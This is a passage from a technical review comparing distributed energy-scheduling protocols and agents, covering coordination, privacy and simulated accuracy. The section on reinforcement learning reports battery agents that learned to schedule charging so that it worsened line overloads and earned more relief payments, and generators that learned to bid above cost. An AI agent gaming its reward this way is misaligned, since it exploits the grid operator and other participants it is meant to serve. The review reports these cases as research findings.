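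Khalid and Pournaras intend that neither household should lose comfort in a swap, but their acceptance rule doesn't ensure this. A household accepts a swap if the value it gives up differs from its preferred value. If a household uses 2 kW but would prefer 3 kW, the rule lets it swap with one that uses 0 kW and wants 2 kW. The first household is then 3 kW from its preference instead of 1 kW, so it is worse off by the paper's own measure of discomfort, which squares these deviations. To prevent this, the agent would have to compare its discomfort before and after the swap. Both households also end up with a different amount of energy for the day, unless another swap makes up for it.

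### LPEP++ compared with COHDA

The Lightweight Power Exchange Protocol, LPEP, collects offers as the contract net does but considers them in combination. It has four steps:

1. An agent that expects a shortage or surplus sends out a notification. Others forward it along a network that follows the power lines, and the search spreads less far if nearby agents can help.
2. Agents that can help reply with offers.
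3. The first agent calculates which offers to take and notifies the agents that made them.
4. Those agents confirm, or withdraw if their forecasts have changed.

In the third step, the agent divides the offers into small blocks of power and time. Each block becomes a variable that is either 1 or 0, and constraints ensure that all blocks of an all-or-nothing offer have the same value. A solver then finds the combinations that exactly cover the gap. In the 5 kW example, it would choose the heat pump and the car.

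The extended version, LPEP++, negotiates several intervals at once and uses fewer blocks. If all blocks must be the same size, offers of 5, 51 and 150 units require 150 blocks, but if the offers mark the block boundaries, they require only three. LPEP++ also has a timer, and when it expires, the agent closes as much of the gap as it can with the offers it has.

Frost and colleagues compared LPEP++ with COHDA in a simulation of six agents, running 100 negotiations with each protocol. The table shows averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

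| | COHDA | LPEP++ |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 69.2 (12.9) | 53.5 (15.7) |
| Message size in bytes | 2,964 (363) | 1,651 (103) |
| Duration in seconds | 0.0185 (0.0048) | 0.0180 (0.023) |

LPEP++ sent 23% fewer messages, and its messages were 44% smaller. The difference in duration is negligible given how much the LPEP++ times varied. Frost and colleagues add that LPEP guarantees the optimal solution and COHDA does not. But their table doesn't include schedule quality, so it doesn't show whether COHDA missed the optimum in any of these negotiations, or by how much.

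The guarantee also covers only the offers that the solver receives, so the solver can find the right answer only if an agent first makes the right request. For example, if A produces 3 kW and B produces 8 kW, and A requests a cut of 1 kW to remove the surplus, B can offer only a cut of 4 kW, which is too much. If A instead plans to raise its output to 6 kW and requests a cut of 4 kW, B's offer fits exactly.

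Six agents are also too few to show how the protocols compare at a realistic size. COHDA's messages grow with the group, which would favour LPEP++. But in LPEP++ a single agent gathers all the offers and solves the whole problem exactly. It therefore acts as a temporary central planner and faces the same combinatorial explosion as a permanent one.

### Policies that agents learn by trial and error

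In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn the highest reward. It learns a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. When several agents learn together, each one's reward depends on what the others have learned. After training, an agent can act immediately, without rounds of messages, and its policy can account for future hours that a simple bid leaves out.

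Pan and colleagues trained policies for 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries. Every 15 minutes, the households trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both submit prices. Each agent receives its own battery level, its surplus or shortage, and the public tariffs. The best learning method reduced the average daily cost per household from €1.20 under honest bidding to between €0.69 and €0.77.

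They also tested a fixed schedule that charges the battery from 11:00 to 15:00 and discharges it from 18:00 to 22:00. A household that does this alone gains about €1.13 a day. As more households copy it, they push up the midday price and push down the evening price, and the gain turns negative once 210 to 240 households take part, which is at most a fifth of the group. So the best outcome requires some households to use their batteries this way and others not to, even if they are all alike. When all agents shared one learned policy, none did. When one of the methods trained a separate policy for each agent, some did and others didn't. When agents exchanged no messages, separate training was the only way for similar agents to end up in different roles.

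In another of their simulations, agents learned a policy that worked against the system's interest. The agents operated batteries and sold relief to a grid operator whenever a line was overloaded. They learned to schedule their charging so that it added to the line's load, and the grid operator then had to buy more relief. With 24 learning agents, the share of hours with such purchases rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. A monitor that excluded this extra charging from the calculation removed most of the effect. In a simulated British wholesale market, generators learned to bid about 1.5 times their costs. That market had 66 generators, far fewer than the many small devices Kok assumes, but the result shows how much his argument for honest bidding depends on having many participants.

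Market rules can matter as much as the learning algorithm. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon P2P Energy Trading among Self-Interested Microgrids* (2026) compares three market mechanisms, using the same algorithm to train four microgrids under each and testing the results over 960 days. Together, the microgrids lost $124 a day under the paper's own mechanism, compared with $186 and $221 under the other two.

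These agents do not negotiate, because none of them revises a proposal in response to another's before the market clears. Pan and colleagues explicitly rule out communication between agents, and each agent submits only a bid, which the market accepts or rejects.

### Language-model agents

A language model can turn a request such as "have the car ready by seven" into a schedule without a specialist to write the constraints. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested five models on scheduling a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger in one home, in more than 1,100 runs. Over seven days, the models achieved 96.7% to 98.0% of the savings that an exact optimiser achieved compared with a simple off-peak timer.

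Low-cost schedules weren't always valid. In some runs, a model explained a deadline correctly and then committed a schedule that missed it. Jonah and colleagues therefore recommend that a separate program check every schedule before a device carries it out. The same check would also suit COHDA or I-EPOS, where one infeasible schedule makes the whole group's total wrong.

An earlier system, *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), uses a coordinating agent and a specialist agent for each of three appliances. Jonah and colleagues report that the system matched the optimum with one model, while two other models scheduled each appliance perfectly on its own but failed to coordinate all three. All these agents work for a single owner, so they have no conflicting interests to negotiate.

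Language models that trade for different owners do face such conflicts. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) describes a double auction in which ten buyers and ten sellers bid over 100 rounds. The grid bought electricity at 10 cents per kWh and sold it at 20, and in theory the local price should settle at 15 cents. GPT-5 mini received its own recent bids and rewards and had to maximise its owner's gain. It traded more than random bidders did, and for the first 40 rounds it also traded more than a simple learning algorithm that mostly repeats its most successful price.

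The price rose from about 14 to 18 cents per kWh and was still rising at the end. Sellers kept asking for slightly more, and buyers kept accepting because grid power cost more. A buyer's gain fell from 6 to 2 cents per kWh, while a seller's rose from 4 to 8. With the simple learning algorithm, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

When Lotfi and colleagues raised both grid tariffs by 7 cents, the language model adapted at once, while the learning algorithm did worse than random bidding. The comparison favours the language model, because the algorithm had learned fixed prices in cents and couldn't update them during the test. If it had learned where to bid between the two tariffs, its bids would have risen with them. The agents in this market set only prices, not schedules, and they exchange bids without making proposals or arguments.

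Simulations with language models can also make cooperation look too easy. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (2026) warns of a cooperative bias that leads simulated households to comply almost uniformly, whatever their incentives. Lotfi and colleagues instructed their sellers to maximise their own gain, and these sellers did not show this bias. How a language-model agent acts for its owner may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on the market.

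*B2G-Agent* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents to help grid operators and building managers reconcile their constraints. One translates between the two sides, one runs simulations and optimisations, and one diagnoses failures. On 200 synthetic tasks, they raised the success rate from 38% to 69%. The agents work together as a single tool, and none represents one side against the other.

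*Conversational Demand Response* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to negotiation. An aggregator's agent asks a household for flexibility, for example 3 kW from 17:00 to 19:00, and offers a payment. The household's agent uses a language model for the conversation and calls an optimiser to calculate the cheapest battery schedule with and without this commitment. If the battery can't deliver the full amount, the optimiser searches for the largest feasible amount. The agent then explains the costs and the payment to the owner, who can accept, refuse or ask for alternatives.

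This resembles a contract net conducted in ordinary language, with the owner making the final decision. El Makroum and colleagues ran six scenarios five times each, and every exchange took less than 12 seconds on average. They measured time and computing effort rather than the quality of the agreements. No scenario included a counter-offer from the aggregator or several households that had to meet a shared target.

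## What agents must know about one another

To match a shared target, an agent needs to know how much power all the other agents together will produce in each interval, but not how much each one will produce. If the target is 10 kW and the others produce 7 kW, its best choice is the schedule closest to 3 kW, whether one agent produces the 7 kW or seven agents produce 1 kW each. Protocols still differ widely in the information they give an agent about the others and in what they reveal about its owner.

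| Protocol | What an agent knows about the others | What it reveals, and to whom | What it never sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| COHDA | the latest known choice of every agent | every schedule it proposes, to the whole group | device limits, penalties, schedules it never proposes |
| I-EPOS | the sum of each child's branch and the last total | the sum of its own branch, to its parent | device limits, schedules it never proposes |
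| PowerMatcher | the clearing price | its bid, to the agent above it | the costs and forecasts behind the bid |
| Repeated price updates | the latest price | its reply to each price, to the coordinator | device limits, penalties |

Besides the data needed for the calculation, COHDA agents receive names and counters so that they can discard old or repeated information. A PowerMatcher bid covers only the next few minutes, but it shows how a device would respond to any price, which a chosen schedule does not.

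Agents that know very little also can't check what they are told. Islam, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination Using Threshold Cryptography* that cars that communicate only with an operator can't easily tell whether it sent other cars a different signal.

### Deciding with outdated information

A COHDA agent's list is usually out of date, and Hinrichs and colleagues expect even a complete list to be outdated as soon as the agent assembles it.

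An old entry is still useful because it records a schedule that its owner can carry out. If B combines its own schedule with one that A has since abandoned, the group could still adopt the combination. If that combination beats the best configuration so far, A returns to its old schedule. A and B found 6 + 4 this way when both started at once.

Missing entries are more misleading. An agent that has heard from only three of 30 units sees a huge gap and picks a high output, although the other 26 units could fill it. It corrects this choice as the list fills up.

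Outdated information also causes temporary setbacks. Suppose A chooses 3 kW and B chooses 8 kW, which misses the 10 kW target by 1 kW. A has an old message in which B chose 4 kW, so it calculates that 6 kW of its own would meet the target. A switches to 6 kW at once, but B stays at 8 kW until A's message arrives. Until then, the total is 14 kW and the error is 4 kW. The error falls to zero when B switches to 4 kW.

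Hinrichs and colleagues traced such setbacks in a simulated negotiation between 30 heat and power units. From step 10 to step 30, the best configuration so far spread through the network and the error fell steadily. At step 30 an agent found a better one, and the error rose while the first agents adopted it. The error began to fall again at step 35, and another new configuration appeared at step 45. The negotiation ended after 185 steps. Only an observer of the whole simulation could see these setbacks. They would not have affected the devices, which don't run a schedule until the negotiation is over.

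I-EPOS agents also use old information, because the total they receive comes from the previous iteration. When the target is the only objective, their parents' vetoes prevent the setbacks this could cause.

### Does a denser network help?

Hinrichs and colleagues also tested whether agents find better schedules when information spreads faster. They compared the plain ring with small-world graphs, which are rings with extra random links. The number of extra links ranged from one for every ten agents to four per agent, which gave agents between 2.2 and 10 neighbours on average. They ran each of the six settings 100 times.

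Network density had no effect on how closely the final schedules matched the target. Negotiations in denser networks took fewer steps, but the agents sent more messages in each step. The total number of messages was lowest with one extra link for every two agents, which gives each agent an average of three neighbours.

This shows that agents can learn about one another slowly without ending up with a worse result, but not that they can manage with incomplete information. Every graph was connected and agents pass on every choice they know of, so an agent with two neighbours eventually receives the same complete list as an agent with ten. Density changed only how soon that happened. The agents also had many schedules to choose from, so many combinations were probably almost equally good.

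Later research casts doubt on whether the result holds generally. In *On the effects of communication topologies on the performance of distributed optimization*, Holly and Nieße (2021) ran COHDA on various networks with different numbers of agents and concluded that the choice of network matters. In *Dynamic communication topologies for distributed heuristics in energy system optimization algorithms*, they write that the choice can influence solution quality by affecting how agents explore possible solutions. One plausible reason is that a good configuration quickly reaches every agent in a dense network, so they all start refining it, whereas distant parts of a sparse network can first develop different configurations.

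### When knowledge stays partial

I-EPOS agents never receive a full list, so every test of I-EPOS also tests how well they coordinate with partial knowledge. *Appliance-level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimisation* (2019) cites tests with about a million possible combinations, in which the agents' solution ranked in the top 33% after one iteration and the top 3.35% after the last. About 35,000 combinations were at least as good as the final one. These figures don't show how much the missing information worsened the result, because the tree and the order of decisions also affect it. Measuring that would require running the same protocol with and without the full list.

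Agents that respond to prices know even less. *Price-Based Distributed Scheduling of Flexible Demands in Energy Communities* (2026) compares a price-based method with a benchmark given all future solar or wind output and car arrivals. The gap in average household cost between the two shrank towards zero as the community grew. Two central methods, one that charged the cars with the least time to spare first and one that repeatedly planned ahead, fell short of the benchmark at every size.

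A large group can be predictable even if its members are not, so setting a good price may not require detailed knowledge of each household. But the simulation drew each household's renewable output independently, which lets surpluses and shortages cancel out. Real neighbours' solar panels are under the same clouds, so the gap would probably shrink more slowly. We can also infer little from this result about small groups such as A and B, for whom no single price leads to 6 + 4.

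### What schedules and sums reveal

Hinrichs and colleagues write that COHDA maintains privacy because agents don't publish their local objectives. *Decentralized Coalition Formation with Agent-based Combinatorial Heuristics* claims that a similar method keeps all information about a device's operating constraints private. Both claims may be true of the messages agents send, but neither covers what others can work out from those messages.

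A schedule alone can reveal private information. *Differentially Private Distributed Estimation and Learning* (2023) warns that exact household energy data can show when someone is at home, what their daily habits are and whether a family member is ill. Device limits are sensitive too. *Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization With Feasible Set Privacy* (2025) gives the example of an electric car whose maximum charge is zero, which suggests that its owner is away.

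A COHDA agent doesn't publish the fact that its car can't charge during the day, but other agents could guess it if none of the car's proposed schedules included daytime charging. They see many proposals, including ones the agent later abandons. In the main test by Hinrichs and colleagues, an agent sent about 250 messages per negotiation, each with its current choice of schedule. Many of these choices were probably repeats, but the different ones together show some of the schedules the device can follow.

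*Appliance-level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimisation* argues that I-EPOS protects privacy because each agent sends its parent only a summed schedule and doesn't disclose its preferences. But the sum a leaf sends is just its own schedule, because it has no children. Flatter trees have more leaves, so in a very flat tree almost every household reveals its schedule to its parent.

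Sums from small branches offer little more protection. *Your bids are showing* (Ravi, 2026) explains that Colorado lets utilities release a total only if it covers at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15% of it. In a full binary tree of 1,023 agents, 896 of the 1,022 sums sent upwards cover fewer than 15 agents and would fail this test. Even a larger branch can expose an individual, because if only one agent in it changes its schedule, the sum changes by exactly the difference between that agent's old and new schedules.

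Agents disclose more in the fairness calculation by Nikolić and colleagues, because they also pass on the sum of their discomforts and the sum of the squared discomforts. A leaf's parent therefore receives the discomfort of the leaf's owner. In a group of three, each agent can subtract its own values from the two totals and calculate the other two discomforts, though it can't always determine which belongs to whom.

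Price-based methods can also reveal penalties that agents never send. In the earlier dual decomposition example, A produces 3 kW at a price of 0 and 2.75 kW at a price of 0.5. A coordinator that sees both replies and knows the penalty is quadratic can work out that it is $(x-3)^2$. The coordinator needs only the group's total to update the price, so sending the replies separately reveals information unnecessarily.

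Replacing names with codes doesn't reliably prevent identification. Ravi tested this on price offers from power stations in the Texas electricity market, where the stations' names are public and can be used to check the guesses. With the names hidden, Ravi used public data to match 25% of 366 generating units to the right plant, and the right plant was among the top five guesses for 45%. These percentages don't apply to households, which don't submit such offers or have such detailed public records. But members of a small energy community may know one another's routines well enough to recognise a schedule without a name.

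### Adding up schedules without seeing them

Secure summation lets a group calculate its total without revealing anyone's contribution. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (Ahluwalia, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses random masks. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel out in the total.

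Suppose E, F and R produce 5, 3 and 2 kW. E and F share the number 40, E and R share 17, and F and R share 25.

| Agent | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | + 40 + 17 | 62 |
| F | 3 | − 40 + 25 | −12 |
| R | 2 | − 17 − 25 | −40 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The coordinator learns that the total is 10 kW, but not how much each agent produces. The agents repeat this with new masks for every interval.

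The masks don't affect schedule quality, because the total is exact. Ahluwalia and colleagues tested the method with ADMM on three simulated plants that separate air into liquid gases. Over 31 days, the plants' total cost was 19.77% lower than if each had planned alone, and within 3.08% of the cost under a central planner. The remaining gap probably comes from the plants' on/off decisions, for which ADMM doesn't guarantee the best result.

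Masking also requires little communication. Once the pairs have agreed on their secrets, each participant sends one message per summation, or 30 messages for 30 agents. Shamir secret sharing, an alternative that splits each value into pieces that are useless on their own, would take 1,770 messages. But masking works only if every message arrives. If F's message were lost in the example, the other two would add up to 22 kW instead of 7 kW.

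Masks also can't protect an agent if all the others collude, because the colluders can subtract their own values from the total. Ahluwalia and colleagues simulated this attack on one plant. The attackers partly knew its operating modes, stock levels, production limits and cost ratios, and they needed about a month of data to reconstruct its private costs accurately. More rounds from the same day helped much less than more days, so agents that negotiate daily would keep giving such attackers useful information.

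Secure summation suits methods whose coordinator needs only one total. It doesn't fit I-EPOS directly, because a parent has to see each child's change separately to accept one and reject another. Bremer and Lehnhoff's 2025 version of COHDA already includes a joint calculation of the sum.

Encryption can protect more complicated calculations. *Privacy-Preserving Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading via Hybrid Secure Computations* (2025) uses random masks and encryption to prevent a seller from reading the data of a buyer below it in the network. *Privacy-Preserving Local Energy Trading Considering Network Fees* (2026) instead splits each household's input among three servers, which run the local market without access to the original values. This is secure only if all three servers follow the protocol and no more than one is used to try to extract the households' data.

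### What added noise costs

Anyone who knows the exact total and all but one of the contributions can calculate the missing one. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise, so that the published result would be almost as likely with or without any one participant's data. The parameter ε limits how much that likelihood can change, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

Ravi measured how much accuracy was lost when such noise was added to monthly totals of power stations' offers. With ε set to 10 for a unit's whole year, the market supply curve stayed within 11% of the true one and the estimated market price within $3 per MWh. An attacker who knew every other unit's offers could have calculated the remaining unit's share of high-price offers exactly from the true totals, but estimates made from the noisy totals had a correlation of only 0.23 with the true shares. The formal guarantee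 is much weaker than this result suggests, because an ε of 10 allows the likelihood of a result to change by a factor of about 22,000.

Noise would probably reduce accuracy more in a negotiation, which needs a value for every interval rather than a monthly total. The relative error is largest for small groups. Suppose each of 30 units produces 3 kW and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 kW to the value it reports. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of 5.5 kW, or 6% of the group's output. With 1,000 units, the standard deviation is 32 kW, or about 1% of output.

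Repeated messages make this worse, because each one reveals a little more. Under the privacy accounting that Ravi uses, an agent that reports 40 times instead of once needs about 6.3 times as much noise in each message for the same overall protection. In the group of 1,000, that would raise the error in each reported total from 1% to almost 7%. Ahluwalia and colleagues suggest noise as a defence against collusion but leave it to future work, warning that it could affect convergence and schedule quality.

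## Simulations of how closely schedules meet the target

In a 2013 simulation by Hinrichs and colleagues, COHDA agents with exact information missed their target by less than 1%. The test used 30 heat and power units, each with 2,000 schedules for four hours in 15-minute intervals. Compared with that result, protecting privacy at the expense of an error of several per cent in the reported total would be a large loss of accuracy.

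In one run, the target values for the 16 intervals added up to 1,004.13 kW and the errors to 7.09 kW, or about 0.7%. The paper gives this as 0.007%, apparently by mistakenly adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.007. On average, the group had to deliver 63 kW in each interval and missed by 0.44 kW, which is less than the minimum output of a single unit. The error stayed below 2.5 kW in every interval.

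Hinrichs and colleagues ran this negotiation 100 times and again found near-optimal results on average. All 100 runs used the same units with the same lists of schedules, and only the network links and message delays changed. So the good match didn't depend on one favorable network, but a different group of units might do better or worse.

### Longer periods, longer lists and larger groups

When Hinrichs and colleagues extended the planning period from 2 to 24 hours, the match between the schedules and the target worsened almost linearly. Longer lists of schedules improved the match again without adding steps or messages to the negotiations.

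A rough count shows why long periods are hard. Thirty units with 2,000 schedules each allow about $10^{99}$ combinations. That is enough to distinguish 1.5 million levels of total power in each of 16 intervals, but only about 11 levels in each of the 96 intervals of a full day. Even the best combination will therefore usually be further from the target over a full day, however well the agents search. Longer lists help, but they can't make up for the whole difference, because keeping the same resolution would require $2{,}000^6$, or about $6 \times 10^{19}$, schedules per unit.

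Pournaras and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 with I-EPOS, whose agents tried to make their total as even as possible. The remaining variance was higher when schedules had more values and lower when agents had more schedules to choose from. Going from 2 to 100 schedules per agent cut it by more than 60%. These schedules were random numbers, so the effect of longer planning periods is not specific to the heat and power simulation.

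Larger groups of COHDA agents came closer to the target, and the number of steps grew no faster than the group. More units provide more ways to correct any one unit's error. Bremer and Lehnhoff saw a similar effect in 2019 with their version of COHDA that searches for a Pareto front. Over 100 runs at each size, the smallest error averaged 0.103 with 4 agents and 0.083 with 50, on the paper's own scale. The standard deviation fell much more sharply, from 0.110 to 0.006, so a small plant can have an acceptable average error and still miss the target badly on a particular day.

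With I-EPOS, the remaining variance rose at first as the group grew, and fell only in large groups. But a larger group has more load to even out. If agents chose among these random schedules at random, the variance of the total would be about 10 for 10 agents and 1,000 for 1,000 agents. The agents can therefore do better than random choice even while the remaining variance rises.

### Matching heat and electricity together

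A plant that supplies both electricity and heat has to meet two targets at once. In 2025, Schrage and colleagues simulated such plants for a full day in 15-minute intervals, with 50 runs per scenario. Their gas-based plant had 25 agents, which controlled 15 solar plants, six gas-fired heat and power units, two heat stores and two batteries. They also simulated it without the storage agents. Their all-electric plant also had 25 agents but used heat pumps, wind and solar power instead of gas.

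| Plant | Storage capacity | Fulfilment of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-based, without storage | none | slightly under 70% |
| Gas-based, with storage | 28 kWh of heat, 28 kWh of electricity | mostly near-complete, two runs below 95% |
| All-electric | 84 kWh of heat, 84 kWh of electricity | about 99% |

Storage helped the gas-based plant come closer to the target because its units produce heat and electricity in a fixed ratio. When demand for heat was relatively high, the agents compromised by producing too much electricity and too little heat. With storage, they could save the surplus for later.

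The all-electric plant had three times the storage capacity, and each of its solar plants was 5.5 times as powerful, but it had to meet the same targets. Its result therefore doesn't show that heat pumps are easier to schedule than gas-fired units.

Schrage and colleagues considered the run times short enough for planning a day ahead. The negotiations took far less time than their 2022 method for storage, which needed more than 30 minutes, but longer than central methods, which need well under a minute. That last figure comes from a study of a single building's energy system, so it only roughly indicates how fast a central planner would solve this problem. The simulation ran all the agents on one processor core. Agents on separate computers could calculate in parallel, but their messages would take longer to arrive.

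Schrage and colleagues tested two versions of the 2022 method's background search, one that combines the owner's and the group's objectives into a single score and one that searches for a Pareto front. They compared both with a simpler evolutionary search and with ordinary COHDA, which chose from 10,000 random schedules.

A group of eight agents controlled five industrial batteries, a pumped storage plant and two solar plants. A group of six controlled an industrial battery, three household batteries with solar panels and two further solar plants. The table gives the average fulfilment over ten runs, with the median in brackets.

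| Method | Eight agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| New search, single score | 89% (98%) | 88% (91%) |
| New search, Pareto front | 92% (92%) | 75% (73%) |
| Simpler search, single score | 39% (39%) | 60% (59%) |
| Simpler search, Pareto front | 73% (82%) | 59% (56%) |
| Random schedules | −47% (−39%) | −100% (−95%) |

Fulfilment is 1 minus the ratio of total error to total target. A group that delivered nothing would score 0%, so the agents with random schedules did worse than they would have by switching everything off. This is strong evidence against using random lists for storage.

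With eight agents, the single-score version had a median of 98% but an average of 89%, because two of the ten runs had very poor results. An operator who negotiates once a day would care more about those two runs than about the median. The group of six had trouble early and late in the day, when its solar panels produced nothing. Its batteries also started at only 10% of their capacity, so they could contribute little energy in the early hours.

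### The best schedule may still miss the target

Fulfilment measures how close a schedule is to the target, not how close it is to the best schedule the plant could have found. Suppose a gas-fired unit produces 1 kW of heat with every kilowatt of electricity, and the targets are 2 kW of electricity and 4 kW of heat. At 2 kW, the unit meets the electricity target but falls 2 kW short on heat. At 4 kW, it meets the heat target but exceeds the electricity target by 2 kW. Any output in between also gives a total error of 2 kW, and no other output does better. The best possible schedule therefore has a fulfilment of 67%.

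The result of slightly under 70% without storage therefore doesn't show how well the agents negotiated. Schrage and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the plant, which could not have met both targets without storage or curtailing renewable power. This explains why the agents missed the targets, but they might still have come closer with better negotiation.

When the agents' schedules match the target very closely, the best combination can't be much better, because no error can be smaller than zero. In the 2013 simulation run by Hinrichs and colleagues, the agents missed the target by 7.09 kW, so the best combination could have been at most 7.09 kW closer. Distance from the best schedule matters most when the match is poor. It also matters when agents weigh owners' penalties, because a close match could then penalize owners more than necessary.

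Few studies measure how far the negotiated schedules are from the best possible ones, mainly because finding the best ones means solving the problem that the heuristic was meant to avoid. In a simulation, the researchers have every agent's list of schedules, so privacy is not an obstacle. An exact solver might still take too long for 30 units with 2,000 schedules each, but even if stopped early, it could at least give a lower limit on the error.

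Researchers can also construct the target so that they know the best possible result in advance. If the target is the sum of one schedule from each agent's list, an error of zero is possible, however large the group. Hinrichs and colleagues instead scaled a random profile to the units' capacity, and they note that no combination of the listed schedules may have matched it exactly. In 2024, Stark and colleagues constructed their target by adding up the highest schedules of all the heat and power units in their simulation. They also made sure that the wind plants could meet the target on their own, so they knew where the ends of the Pareto front lay.

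### Checking every combination

For small groups, a computer can check every combination. Pournaras and colleagues did this for groups with 1,048,576 combinations, using random schedules, household energy data and bike-sharing data. They ranked the I-EPOS result among all the combinations, with 1 as the best.

| Data | 10 agents with 4 schedules each | 20 agents with 2 schedules each |
|---|---|---|
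| Random schedules | 44 | 1 |
| Bike sharing | 5,778 | 8 |
| Household energy, morning | 13,977 | 49 |
| Household energy, evening | 35,139 | 1 |

The larger groups did better on all four data sets, although the number of combinations was the same. In two cases they found the best combination. This suggests that the protocol works better with many agents that have few options each than with a few agents that have many.

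However, a rank doesn't show how much worse a result is than the best one. In the example of agents A and B, the combination 3 + 8 misses the target by 1 kW and ranks second out of four. It would still rank second if it missed by 2.9 kW, because the next combination misses by 3 kW. Rank 35,139 could likewise mean a variance barely above the minimum or several times the minimum.

Percentile ranks also become meaningless in large plants. The household result with rank 35,139 is in the top 3.35%. Among the $10^{99}$ combinations of the 30 heat and power units, a result at the same percentile would have more than $10^{97}$ better combinations ahead of it.

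A difference in cost is more useful to an operator. Ahluwalia and colleagues reported one for ADMM, but only for a group of three plants.

### Comparisons with a central solver

Stark and colleagues compared their version of COHDA with NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that needs all the variables in one place. They used three mathematical test problems with known Pareto fronts. Each of 30 agents controlled one variable, and both methods represented the front with 25 points. The gap in the table is the difference between the known hypervolume and the average hypervolume over 100 runs, so a smaller gap is better.

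| Problem | Known hypervolume | Gap left by the agents | Gap left by NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT1, a front without dents | 7.256 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| ZDT2, a front with a dent | 6.923 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| ZDT3, a front in five pieces | 7.712 | 0.013 | 0.030 |

The agents did slightly better than the central method on all three problems. On ZDT1 and ZDT2, most of their remaining gap comes from the limit of 25 points. Even ideally placed points would leave about 0.018 uncovered, so the agents could have improved very little.

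These problems are much easier to divide among agents than scheduling is, though. In all three, 29 of the 30 variables have a best value of zero whatever the other variables are, so each of those agents could find its best value alone. An agent in a virtual power plant has to react to the other agents' choices. Stark and colleagues also point out that their agents' search method, which moves in large random steps towards the ends of the allowed range, may suit these problems better than others. NSGA-II is itself a heuristic, so beating it doesn't prove that a result is optimal.

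Their own scheduling test, with 15 heat and power units and 15 wind plants, had no central comparison. They didn't know the true front, so they pooled the results of 30 runs with the same search settings and compared runs with the pooled front. With one group of settings, a typical run reached a hypervolume of 0.421, or 94% of that of its pooled front. With other settings, the pooled front had a hypervolume of 1.012. The same run reached only 42% of that, so its 94% score did not mean it was close to the best possible result.

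### COHDA against I-EPOS

Pournaras and colleagues, who developed I-EPOS, made the most direct comparison of the two protocols. They gave 1,000 agents 16 random schedules each, with 100 values per schedule, and repeated the test 50 times. If the agents chose blindly, the variance would be about 1,000. I-EPOS reduced it to 480 in the first iteration and to 3.2 by the thirtieth, and typically stopped improving after 14 iterations.

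COHDA eventually reached about the same variance, but it needed more computation and far more data, measured along the longest chain of steps that must run one after another.

The test was not entirely even, because Pournaras and colleagues ran COHDA on a tree, whereas its developers mostly used rings with extra links. A different network might have changed COHDA's speed or the amount of data it sent. The agents also had to flatten their total rather than follow a target profile. The comparison still supports the claim that agents that receive only sums can do as well as agents that receive every choice, at least when there are many agents and the schedules are random.

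The same study tested a more thorough search at each step, in which parents tried every combination of their children's schedules. This lowered the variance after the first iteration from 480 to 300, but the variance after the last iteration was 3.3, no better than with the simpler method. Repeating the exchange therefore reduced the variance far more than searching harder at each step.

Pournaras and colleagues also gave every agent the same signal, calculated from the group's total in the previous iteration. Each agent chose the schedule that scored best against that signal, much as it would choose the cheapest schedule at given prices. The final variance was 12, almost four times as high as with ordinary I-EPOS, even though parents could still reject changes. This fits the earlier finding that identical prices lead many devices to respond in the same way.

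More recent work has not settled which protocol produces better schedules. Nikolić and colleagues chose I-EPOS over COHDA for their 2026 tests mainly because COHDA agents exchange all the information they have, not because of a difference in schedule quality. The comparison of COHDA with LPEP++ did not cover quality either.

### Simulated devices, invented targets and no grid

All these tests stop when the agents have agreed on a schedule, and none simulates its delivery. The simulated devices are also more predictable than real ones. In the 2025 study by Schrage and colleagues, heat pumps have the same efficiency all day, although real ones are less efficient in colder weather, and all the solar plants follow a single local profile with random noise added. The 2022 storage tests assume perfect knowledge of market prices. A fulfilment of 99% therefore measures how closely a plan meets the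 target under ideal forecasts, and the power actually delivered could be further from it.

Real consumption data solve only part of this problem, because a simulation may still have to assume how flexible households are. Pournaras and colleagues used measurements from 1,000 households in the US Pacific Northwest on one day in July 2014. I-EPOS lowered the morning peak from 935 to 792 kW and the evening peak from 802 to 713 kW, reductions of 15% and 11%. But the researchers created each agent's alternative schedules by moving the household's entire measured consumption earlier or later by up to 30 minutes. A water heater might allow that, but people would also have had to move their cooking and lighting.

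Random targets make it hard to tell whether a real plant would do better or worse. An operator who bids on a market can use the forecast heat demand to sell a profile that suits the units, which should make the target easier to match. A grid operator with an overloaded line might instead ask for power just when the heat stores are full and the units have to stop. Hinrichs and colleagues scaled their random target to the group's capacity, so their result is little evidence of how well a plant would meet requests near the limit of what it can deliver.

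The largest omission is the grid. The error depends only on the sum of the schedules, not on where the power is produced. If one unit produces 3 kW more and another produces 3 kW less, the error stays the same, even if the extra power overloads a line in the first unit's street. A group could therefore meet its target to within 0.7% with schedules that would overload the local grid.

Adding grid limits would leave fewer usable combinations and probably worsen the match. Agents would also need to know more about one another. For example, they can respect a cap on the total output of all units in one area only if they know which units are there. Stark and colleagues give this example and suggest preparing the information so that only selected agents can interpret it, but their scheduling test includes no such cap.

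## Simulations of selfish and altruistic agents

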